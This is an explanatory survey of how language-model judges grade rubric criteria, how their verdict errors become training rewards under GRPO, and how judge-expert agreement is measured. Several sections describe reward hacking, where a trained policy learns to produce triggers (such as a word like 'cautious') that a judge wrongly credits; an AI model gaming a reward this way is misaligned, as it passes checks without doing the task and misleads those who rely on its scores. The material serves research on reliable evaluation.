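# How reliably language models grade rubric criteria, and what their errors do to the models trained on the grades

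## From a rubric to a training reward

In language model training and testing, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging answers to one prompt or one kind of task. A language model, called the judge, reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion, and a formula turns these verdicts into a score. Developers first used these scores to compare finished models. Since about 2025, they have also used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model (the policy) writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind of answer that scored well. Wrong verdicts make test results less accurate. When the scores are used as rewards, wrong verdicts also change the policy, which may learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly credits.

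Rubrics entered training because the most successful form of reinforcement learning needs an answer key. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs generated code against tests. Clinical questions have no such key. One substitute is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, but it needs a great many comparisons and its scores tend to depend on length and formatting. Another is a judge that gives each answer an overall mark from 1 to 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the usual starting point for the rubric method, proposed breaking that mark into separate criteria. In this method, an answer key is a rubric with a single criterion. Rubrics can also be used alongside a key, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*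 (2026) notes, because a correct final answer can come from bad reasoning.

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on grades from GPT-4o-mini. Their best variant beat the same model trained on direct 1–10 marks by up to 31%, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. Part of the HealthBench gain may come from fitting that particular judge, since GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so this concern doesn't apply there. The best variant showed the judge the whole rubric and took one overall mark from it. Adding up separate verdicts came second, but it lets anyone check each verdict.

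### One question, four criteria

One of the medical prompts concerns a 50-year-old man of 65 kg with severe metabolic acidosis (blood that is far too acid) and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer multiplies deficit, weight and 0.3 to get 780 mEq, then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, of which four are enough here, slightly shortened:

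- applies the formula (weight 5)
- recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours (weight 5)
- explains that the first dose is deliberately partial, to avoid overcorrection (weight 4)
- gives the full calculated amount without mentioning the risks of rapid overcorrection (weight −1)

Suppose the policy answers with the calculation, recommends 150 mEq over four hours, and stops. A correct judge returns met, met, not met, not met. To turn verdicts into a reward, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a normalized weighted sum:

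$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. The answer earns 5 for the formula, 5 for the dose, nothing for the missing explanation, and 1 for the fault it avoided. That makes 11 out of 15, so the reward is 0.73. The reward always lies between 0 and 1.

For a negative criterion, the judge has to report whether the fault is present. A judge that instead reports whether the answer is good turns a penalty into a bonus. Mahmoud and colleagues address this with two worked examples in their grading prompt, which explain that the correct verdict for a concise answer on the criterion "Is overly verbose" is "not met". Gunjal and colleagues avoided the problem in their training runs by rewording faults as virtues, such as "The response avoids misinformation", and giving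 them positive weights. The training rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues also contain only positive weights.

HealthBench does have negative items, and its own convention subtracts them from the numerator and divides by the positive points alone. Under that convention, the bicarbonate answer would score 10 out of 14, or 0.71. For a single prompt, the choice of convention hardly matters, because each score is a linear rescaling of the other, so the ranking of answers stays the same. But absolute scores can differ widely. When Mahmoud and colleagues rescored HealthBench with the formula above, their untrained model's score rose from 0.212 to 0.474 on the same answers.

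### From reward to update

Most of the work on rubric rewards in these pages of the literature uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the judge scores all of them. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response, that is, how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

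$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar R$ is the average reward in its group and $s$ is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the words in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule removes any gain from moving a probability too far in a single update. Then the policy writes new responses and the cycle repeats. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a separate network to predict a response's expected score. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is also why GRPO runs usually draw many responses per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64, while Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues drew 16.

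A group of four is enough to see the arithmetic. Response B is the one from above.

| Response | Formula (5) | 150 mEq (5) | Explanation (4) | Full dose, no warning (−1) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calculates, recommends 150 mEq, explains why | met | met | met | not met | 1.00 | +1.30 |
| B: calculates, recommends 150 mEq | met | met | not met | not met | 0.73 | +0.56 |
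| C: calculates, recommends all 780 mEq, no warning | met | not met | not met | met | 0.33 | −0.56 |
| D: recommends bicarbonate "with caution", no figures | not met | not met | not met | not met | 0.07 | −1.30 |

Each response's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others in the group. If all four responses had scored 0.73, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. One wrong verdict therefore affects the whole group. If the judge wrongly credits B with explaining the dose, B's score rises to 1.00 and ties with A's. Both then have an advantage of +0.97, and the policy no longer gains anything by explaining the dose. C's advantage falls to −0.65, although neither its text nor its verdicts changed.

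Usually the reward is not the only thing in the objective. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) gives the common form in one line, which in the notation used here reads:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$ over prompts $x$ and responses $y$. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a fixed model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the one training started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ at 0.04 and Mahmoud and colleagues at 0.01. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also includes the penalty, but *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it "for simplicity and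 memory saving", and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out as well. The penalty is the same whether the policy moves toward better answers or equally far toward answers the judge overrates. The value of $\beta$ therefore affects how far a grading error can move the policy, and two studies that use different values are not directly comparable.

### How often a judge errs

Two rates describe a judge's errors. The false positive rate is the share of truly unmet criteria that the judge marks as met, and the false negative rate is the share of truly met criteria that it marks as not met. Both refer to the verdict, not to the reward: on a criterion with negative weight, a false positive costs the response points. Youden's J combines the two rates:

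$$J = 1-\text{false positive rate}-\text{false negative rate}$$

J also equals the rate at which the judge marks a criterion as met when the response meets it, minus the rate at which it does so when the response does not. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flips a coin has a J of 0, and so does one that marks everything as met, because its false positive rate is 1 and its false negative rate is 0. A judge with a negative J marks criteria as met more often when the response fails them than when it meets them.

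Papers use different denominators when they report false positives and false negatives. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a panel of three stronger models on medical criteria and reported 82.9% agreement, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. The three numbers add up to 100, so the last two are shares of all verdicts, not rates in the sense above. Converting them to rates requires knowing what share of the criteria the responses truly met. If it was 30%, which is roughly what the same paper finds for this policy before training, the false positive rate is 10.3/70, or about 15%, the false negative rate is 6.8/30, or about 23%, and J is roughly 0.63. On these assumptions, GPT-4o-mini is more likely to miss a criterion that a response meets than to credit one that it does not, even though false positives make up a larger share of all verdicts.

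### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two judges with the same error rates can have quite different effects on a policy. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws the relevant distinction. It used programmed checkers on arithmetic problems, but its definitions also apply to verdicts on criteria.

An error is random if, once the true verdict is fixed, it does not depend on the prompt or the response. For example, a judge makes random errors if it has a one in ten chance of getting any verdict wrong, regardless of the prompt or response. Its error rates stay the same throughout training because nothing the policy writes can change them. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the prompt or the response. For example, a judge might credit the explanation criterion whenever the answer contains the word "cautious". Its error rates can change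 during training because the policy may learn to write "cautious" more often. If the word instead caused false negatives, the policy might learn to write it less often.

A policy cannot exploit every systematic error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on both the judge and the policy. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". One of their models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the word during training, so the flaw had no effect on that model. They also built checkers that wrongly accepted answers whose length fell within a certain range. Hitting that range was hard, and the false positive rate stayed below 0.3 in most settings.

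### Judge error and specification error

All of this concerns a judge that misapplies a rubric. In the bicarbonate example, the criterion calls for an explanation and B gives none. A judge that marks the criterion as met because a dose of 150 mEq out of 780 suggests a partial correction has made an error.

A specification error is a flaw in the rubric itself, so it remains even if every verdict is right. The science prompts of Gunjal and colleagues include a question about boric acid that also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric repeats the word and gives 4 of its 25 points for explaining how immulcifiers could modify solubility. A response that tells the user no such substance exists, and doesn't discuss it further, loses those points even under a perfect judge. Rubrics can also be incomplete.

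The two faults need different measurements. The training reward is the score from the judge used in training. Applying the same formula to more trusted verdicts, from physicians or a panel of stronger models, gives a reference reward, which is used only for measurement. Both rewards use the same rubric, so a gap between them indicates a difference between the judges and cannot reveal a fault in the rubric. To find a fault in the rubric, someone has to assess the answers without it. The reference reward can also be wrong, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel only as a stronger reference.

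For a single response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the judged score then splits into three parts:

$$\text{judged score}(x,y)=\text{true rubric score}(x,y)+\text{bias}(x,y)+\text{noise}$$

The split follows Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, except that the first term here is the score that correct verdicts would give, rather than the underlying aim of the task. This keeps specification error out of the equation. Under GRPO, bias does harm only if it depends on the response. A judge that gives every answer to a prompt 0.1 too much also raises the group's average by 0.1, so the advantages don't change. But a judge that gives 0.27 too much (4 points of 15) only to answers containing "cautious" changes which answers score highest. The equation simplifies the effect of random errors. Because verdicts are yes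 or no, a random error can only lower the score on a criterion that the response meets and raise it on one that it doesn't, so random errors pull scores together on average as well as scattering them.

The noise term can include errors that the judge repeats every time it grades the same response. Developers can remove most of the variation between runs by always taking the judge's most probable output, but the judge may still accept "about 150 mEq over the first four hours" and reject "roughly 150 mEq, spread across the initial four-hour window". Ordinary programs can be just as sensitive to wording. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted anywhere from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten answers, all of them mathematically identical to the reference. A fully deterministic judge's errors are not strictly random, because the prompt and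 the response determine its verdict. But if those errors depend on accidents of wording in which the policy finds no pattern, they affect training much as random errors would. Grading the same responses twice won't reveal them, because the verdicts will match, so finding them requires a comparison with more trusted verdicts.

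## Agreement between model judges and people on single criteria

Researchers usually find a judge's errors by comparing its decisions with those of qualified people on the same criteria and answers. They have done this in medicine, law, finance and chemistry. Many report macro-F1, on which guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. Judges have scored from 0.67 to 0.85 against experts. The quality of the judge explains only part of this spread, and much of the rest depends on who supplied the labels and which answers they read. A judge's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agreed with one another.

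### Four measures of the same verdicts

Raw agreement is the share of criteria on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It makes a judge look more reliable than it is when most verdicts go one way. If answers meet 80% of their criteria, a judge that marks every criterion as met will agree with a perfect expert 80% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

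$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each of the two graders gave "met" verdicts at random, at their own observed rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Macro-F1 scores the two verdicts separately and averages the results:

$$F_{\text{met}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}\qquad F_{\text{not met}}=\frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN}\qquad \text{macro-F1}=\frac{F_{\text{met}}+F_{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

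$TP$ is the number of criteria that both the judge and the expert mark as met, and $TN$ is the number that both mark as not met. $FP$ is the number that only the judge marks as met, and $FN$ is the number that only the expert marks as met. Macro-F1 gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the common one. *LiveMedBench* (2026) and *ClinConsensus* (2026), two medical benchmarks that follow HealthBench's procedure, give this as the reason for preferring macro-F1 to raw agreement.

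Suppose that answers meet 800 of 1,000 criteria. The judge marks "met" on 760 of those 800 (95%) and on 100 of the other 200 (50%). It is right on the 760 and on the 100 unmet criteria that it marks "not met", so agreement is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. It marks "met" on 760 + 100 = 860 criteria, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.716, and kappa is (0.860 − 0.716)/(1 − 0.716) = 0.51. The F1 scores are 0.92 for "met" and 0.59 for "not met", which average 0.75. Youden's J is 1 − 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

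This judge marks half of the unmet criteria as met, even though it agrees with people on 86% of all criteria. The table also shows two variations.

| Judge and answers | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from the example, 800 of 1,000 criteria met | 86% | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Judge that marks everything as met, 800 of 1,000 met | 80% | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Judge from the example, 300 of 1,000 criteria met | 64% | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

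When the judge from the example grades weaker answers, which meet only 300 criteria, its agreement drops by 22 points even though its two error rates haven't changed. The judge errs more often on unmet criteria, and there are now 700 of those instead of 200. J stays the same because it depends only on the error rates.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar judge in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model. It agreed with their panel of three stronger models on 61.9% of medical criteria. False positives made up 37.1% of all verdicts and false negatives 1.0%. If the answers met about 30% of the criteria, the false positive rate was 53%, the false negative rate 3% and J about 0.44. With those same error rates, the model would have agreed with the panel on 87% of criteria if the answers had met 80% of them.

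Kappa can also mislead when one verdict is very common. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medical practice and had pairs of physicians check whether each rewritten criterion needed a correction. The physicians agreed on 93.7% of the criteria, but kappa was near zero because they had marked about 97% of the criteria as having no issue, and chance alone would then produce about 93.5% agreement. The physicians may have been careful and right throughout, but with so few faulty criteria, the data can't distinguish careful reviewers from inattentive ones.

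### How judges compare with experts

HealthBench has the largest of these sets of expert verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, counted 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The criteria come from a pool of 34 that apply to many conversations, and usually two physicians graded each case. The HealthBench team tested GPT-4.1 as the judge and got a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707. The figure is therefore reproducible, at least with the same judge, prompt and physicians' labels.

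In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had professionals write 1,100 law and finance tasks with rubrics of 10 to 30 criteria each. To choose a judge, they compared three models with two experts on 101 of them. Mahmoud and colleagues tested more recent models on 100 medical and 100 science prompts, with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. Hisada and colleagues tested nine judge configurations, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on 997 criteria from 77 cases. Two physicians graded each case independently, and a group that included physicians then settled their disagreements.

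| Expert labels | Judge | Macro-F1, judge against experts | Macro-F1, experts against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, figures from Borgohain and Mariathas | GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.57–0.73, depending on theme |
| Law and finance, Akyürek and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| | o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.813 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.813 |
| Medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 0.797 | none reported |
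| | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.806 | none reported |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | none reported |
| Science, Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 0.794 | none reported |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.807 | none reported |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.813 | none reported |
| Japanese consultations, Hisada and colleagues | nine configurations | 0.795–0.851 | 0.756 |

GPT-4.1 was scored on both HealthBench and PRBench, and its two scores are further apart than those of any two judges on the same set of labels. This gap may partly reflect differences between the benchmarks. HealthBench's criteria are general, while each criterion in PRBench, which covers law and finance, was written for a single task, with instructions that most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it. Macro-F1 also depends on the share of criteria that answers meet. Physicians marked 77% as met in HealthBench, and the share in PRBench may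 have been different.

In the Japanese test, the judge's size mattered less than one might expect. The highest score, 0.851, went to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that Hisada and colleagues ran on a single graphics processor. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.795. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.8-27B is 0.826 to 0.874, so the order at the top is uncertain, but GPT-6.1-Sol scored lower than sampling error would explain.

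In law and finance, the best judges, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, grade about as well as an expert. GPT-4.1 is slightly ahead of the experts on kappa (0.605 against 0.589) and slightly behind on macro-F1, but with only 101 tasks, neither difference means much. Mahmoud and colleagues had no figure for agreement between their own experts, so they compared their judges with the ranges from HealthBench and PRBench. That comparison is weak because the label sets differ so much.

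The judges' scores in the Japanese test aren't comparable with the physicians' agreement with each other, 0.756, which all nine judges exceeded. Hisada and colleagues measured the judges against the final labels, after the disagreements had been settled. Against those labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, better than every judge. But this comparison favors the physicians, because the final labels come largely from them. When they disagreed on a yes-or-no criterion, the final label had to match one of them. They disagreed on 24.4% of the criteria, so their scores would average 1 − 0.244/2 = 0.878 however good or bad their judgment, and the two reported scores do have this average.

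A fairer design scores each person against a reference that excludes their own grades. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians graded the same 159 answers without seeing one another's verdicts. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician decided any criterion on which those two disagreed.

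In another test in the Japanese study, however, judges agreed with physicians less than the physicians agreed with one another. The study's 79 consultations overlap with the HealthBench cases that physicians had graded in English. On 52 of those cases, English-language judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the original physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another. The answers, criteria and language all differ from the main test, so it is hard to tell which of them explains the different result. A claim that judges match or exceed physicians therefore needs to specify which labels the judges were compared with.

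### What errors in the experts' labels do

Experts make mistakes too, and their mistakes limit the agreement that any judge can show. Suppose each expert gives the correct verdict with probability $q$, the judge does so with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. Then:

$$\text{judge–expert agreement}=aq+(1-a)(1-q)\qquad \text{expert–expert agreement}=q^2+(1-q)^2$$

If experts are each right on 90% of criteria, a perfect judge agrees with any one of them 90% of the time. Two experts agree with each other only 82% of the time, because both are right on 81% of criteria and both are wrong on 1%. A judge that also agrees with an expert 82% of the time is as accurate as one expert and can still improve, since it is wrong on 10% of criteria. A judge can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other.

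Using several labelers raises the limit. If three experts each have the same 90% accuracy, their majority is right 97% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with it 97% of the time. This is one reason scores against settled or majority labels tend to be higher than scores against individual labelers.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score on HealthBench mostly reflects disagreement among the physicians, who split on 22.5% of cases, rather than the model judging worse than people do. The equations above allow a rough check. If two physicians agree on 77.5% of cases, each is right about 87% of the time. Since physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, a perfect judge would have a macro-F1 of about 0.78 against a single physician, and two physicians would score about 0.68 against each other. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, so on these assumptions it grades slightly better than one physician,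 but label errors don't explain all of its shortfall from a perfect score.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash grade long-form student answers to college chemistry exam questions, using 27 criteria that human graders had already applied. Gemini agreed with the graders on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. An earlier study had reached 86.8% with RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, by training it on the graders' own verdicts. RoBERTa could not have predicted random errors in the test labels, so at least 6 points of the 19-point disagreement that remained after Gemini saw five examples must come from systematic mistakes or a failure to follow these particular graders' conventions.

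Label errors also make judges look more alike. If experts are right 90% of the time, a judge that is right on 95% of criteria agrees with them on 86%, and a judge that is right on 85% agrees with them on 78%. The 10-point difference in accuracy becomes an 8-point difference in agreement, or 6 points if the experts are right 80% of the time. This may have happened in the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with their panel of strong models on 92.1% of science criteria, and GPT-4o-mini on 75.8%. The two judges' macro-F1 scores against human experts in science were closer, at 0.801 and 0.745. The two comparisons used different answers and measures, so the gaps aren't directly comparable, but anyone choosing a judge from the expert scores alone could easily underestimate how much worse GPT-4o-mini is.

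Each member of the panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but scored only about 0.80 against experts. The models may be mostly right and the experts' labels noisy. Or the models may share mistakes that the experts don't make, in which case GPT-OSS-120B scores well against the panel partly because it makes the same mistakes, and a reference reward computed from the panel's verdicts would contain them too. Agreement figures can't show which explanation is correct, so someone would have to go back to the disputed criteria and work out who was right.

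The calculations so far assume that the experts' errors are independent. If several experts misread an ambiguous criterion in the same way, they agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and a judge that reads it correctly gets a lower agreement score. Borgohain and Mariathas examined the sources of disagreement among HealthBench's physicians. Differences in the physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the particular combination of answer, criterion and physician. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

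Missing information in the question had the clearest effect on disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the user had left out relevant context or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.2% of cases without such uncertainty and 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer, more complete prompts might therefore make the labels more consistent, but this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from stable differences of opinion.

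This matters for training because a judge and a pool of physicians can have the same agreement score but make different kinds of error. The physicians' errors are spread over 186 people with little shared tendency to be strict or lenient. In a training run, a single judge usually grades every answer, so any tendency it has affects all of them. All nine judges in the Japanese test were stricter than the final labels, scoring answers 0.05 to 0.22 too low on average, out of a maximum of 1. In the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, most judges were too lenient compared with the panel. A strict judge may fail to reward real improvements and a lenient one may reward improvements that never happened, but kappa and macro-F1 don't show which error to expect.

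### Correct totals from incorrect verdicts

Some evaluations check only whether the judge's total scores match those of experts. This is a much weaker test than checking agreement on each criterion, because errors on different criteria can cancel out in the total.

Suppose a judge grading the four bicarbonate answers from the previous section never credits the formula and always credits the dose of 150 mEq. Answer C applies the formula but recommends the wrong dose, so the judge gets both criteria wrong, yet its total of 5 points out of 15 is correct. If the judge were tested only on answers like C, its total scores would look perfect. But answer B, which has both the formula and the right dose, falls from 0.73 to 0.40. Answer D, which makes a vague recommendation with no figures, rises from 0.07 to 0.40, the same score as B's correct calculation.

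GRPO uses only the total score, so grading errors that cancel within one answer do no harm for that answer. But whether they cancel depends on which criteria the answer meets. In this example, a policy would earn no points for keeping the calculation and could get the points for the dose without recommending one.

Averaging over many answers hides even more disagreement between judges. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three research systems on 931 criteria. The two judges ranked the systems in the same order but agreed on only 78.5% of individual verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They also disagreed about the size of the differences between systems. OpenAI's system scored 0.62 with one judge and 0.77 with the other.

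Hisada and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the rubric and kept the judge. They graded the same answers with machine-translated criteria and with criteria adapted to Japan. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded unchanged criteria again, but the average score moved by only 0.018. One criterion, worth 9 points, originally asked for Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers met the translated version, while 48 met the Japanese one. Changes elsewhere in the rubrics partly offset even shifts this large.

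Cancellation also explains why judges with nearly identical agreement on single criteria can differ on totals. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 had macro-F1 scores of 0.851 and 0.850 in the Japanese test, but their average errors on the total score of a case were 0.144 and 0.187. Opus was stricter, and errors that are mostly in the same direction add up instead of cancelling. The weights also matter, because a mistake on a 10-point criterion changes the total ten times as much as one on a 1-point criterion. The two physicians' totals differed by 0.235 on average, so none of these totals is precise.

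GRPO depends on the judge putting several answers to the same prompt in the right order, with roughly the right spacing between their scores. Hisada and colleagues had expert labels for only one answer per case, so their data can show whether a judge tells good answers from bad ones across cases, but not whether it can distinguish sixteen attempts at the same question by the same policy. Those attempts are likely to resemble one another more than answers from different models do, and may differ on only a few borderline criteria.

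### Answers from another model

An agreement score applies only to the set of answers it was measured on. One reason, shown in the worked example, is that agreement, kappa and macro-F1 all change when a different model meets more or fewer of the criteria, even if the judge's error rates stay fixed. Estimating agreement on another model's answers requires the judge's two error rates separately and an estimate of how many criteria those answers meet.

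Error rates can also vary by subject. When Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade science answers from the same small policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, false positives made up 19.8% of all verdicts, almost twice the share in medicine, while false negatives were rarer, at 4.4%. Older judges' agreement with people varied even more across tasks when they graded on rating scales. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) compared ratings by GPT-4o and four other models with human ratings. The correlations were around 0.8 to 0.9 for conversations, about 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers.

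Most validation studies use answers from stronger models than those trained with rubric rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues' expert labels cover answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but the model they trained in their main experiments was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They acknowledge that the labels support the panel's general competence as a grader but don't directly validate it on that model's answers. In the Japanese study by Hisada and colleagues, physicians graded answers by Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. The researchers then used the chosen judge to score 18 models, some with only 8 billion parameters. A small model's answer may mention the right drug but garble the reason for using it, and a judge can do well on fluent, mostly correct answers without having been tested on such errors.

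The policy also changes during training, so labels collected on its first answers show the judge's accuracy only at the start of the run. To know whether the judge is still accurate several hundred updates later, researchers need new expert labels on the policy's answers from that point.

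## Which criteria are hard to grade, and how the grading procedure matters

A judge that does well on average can still grade particular kinds of criteria badly. Its accuracy also depends on whether it grades one criterion or the whole rubric in each call, and whether it writes out its reasons before giving a grade. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, one made from ordinary chat requests and the other from long research reports and coding sessions.

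### Why scores on disputed criteria are so low

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The criteria come from existing tests of instruction following, and people wrote or checked all of them. Nine open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, wrote the answers. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. Guessing scores 50%, and the measure equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's J.

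The researchers started with 20,685 criteria. To find the difficult ones, they used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 as judges:

1. Each judge graded an answer's whole list of criteria in one call. The researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. Each judge graded the remaining criteria individually and gave reasons. If all four now agreed, the case went into the easy subset, with their shared verdict as its label. This produced 2,034 cases.
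3. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If these two agreed, the case went into the hard subset, which has 1,452 cases. The researchers dropped the others.

GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy subset and 55.97% on the hard one, which corresponds to a J of only 0.12. Among newer judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the hard subset, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%.

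None of these figures is a typical accuracy. The four judges disagreed on every hard case, so between one and three of them were right each time, and their average accuracy on those cases had to fall between 25% and 75% however well they grade in general. GPT-4o wasn't one of the four, but many of the same cases are probably hard for it too. The hard subset is 7% of the original criteria and the easy subset is 10%. If GPT-4o is right on 90% to 97% of the remaining criteria, its accuracy over the whole pool is roughly 87% to 93%.

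Errors in the labels lower the scores further. On a separate set of disputed cases that people had labeled, the procedure with two reasoning models matched the human labels 85.4% of the time. A judge that always agreed with people would therefore score only about 85% on the hard subset, and Gemini 3 Pro is already close to that. o3, which helped set the labels, scored highest at 84.8%. The subset is more useful for comparing judges that weren't used to build it. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 75.9%, 20 points more than GPT-4o.

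### Errors by type of criterion

Pan and colleagues also sorted the criteria into 13 types and reported the accuracy of Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4o and o3-mini on each type. The table shows their figures converted to error rates.

| Type | Example, shortened | Average error | Best to worst judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | changes every "God only knows" to "Nobody knows" | 25.3% | 13.4–33.7% |
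| Role or persona | writes as a painfully shy 11-year-old girl | 24.4% | 18.4–28.9% |
| Quality | each sentence has a clear meaning | 23.6% | 16.8–27.5% |
| Topic scope | four questions are about Greek mythology | 23.1% | 16.5–27.1% |
| Format or structure | is a travelogue video script | 21.6% | 13.9–33.2% |
| Conditional logic | gives a set error message if it can't answer | 21.1% | 15.2–28.2% |
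| Required content | gives a length of stay for each destination | 20.8% | 13.2–27.7% |
| Language | uses only the future tense | 20.2% | 10.6–29.8% |
| Quantity | cites at least three clues per explanation | 19.4% | 11.4–31.3% |
| Forbidden content | avoids the letter "e" | 19.1% | 12.2–28.6% |
| Style or tone | keeps a friendly tone throughout | 18.9% | 13.0–21.0% |
| Order | lists items from oldest to newest | 18.7% | 5.3–38.7% |
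| Coherence across turns | combines two earlier messages | 17.6% | 9.0–25.8% |

The average error differs by less than 8 points between types, but the best and worst judges on a single type differ by as much as 33 points. Tone is among the easier types, even though it sounds subjective. Because the benchmark contains only criteria on which the judges initially disagreed, the table covers only the difficult cases of each type and can't show which type causes the most errors in an ordinary rubric. For instance, judges may agree on nearly all word counts, but the benchmark would include only the ones they disagreed on.

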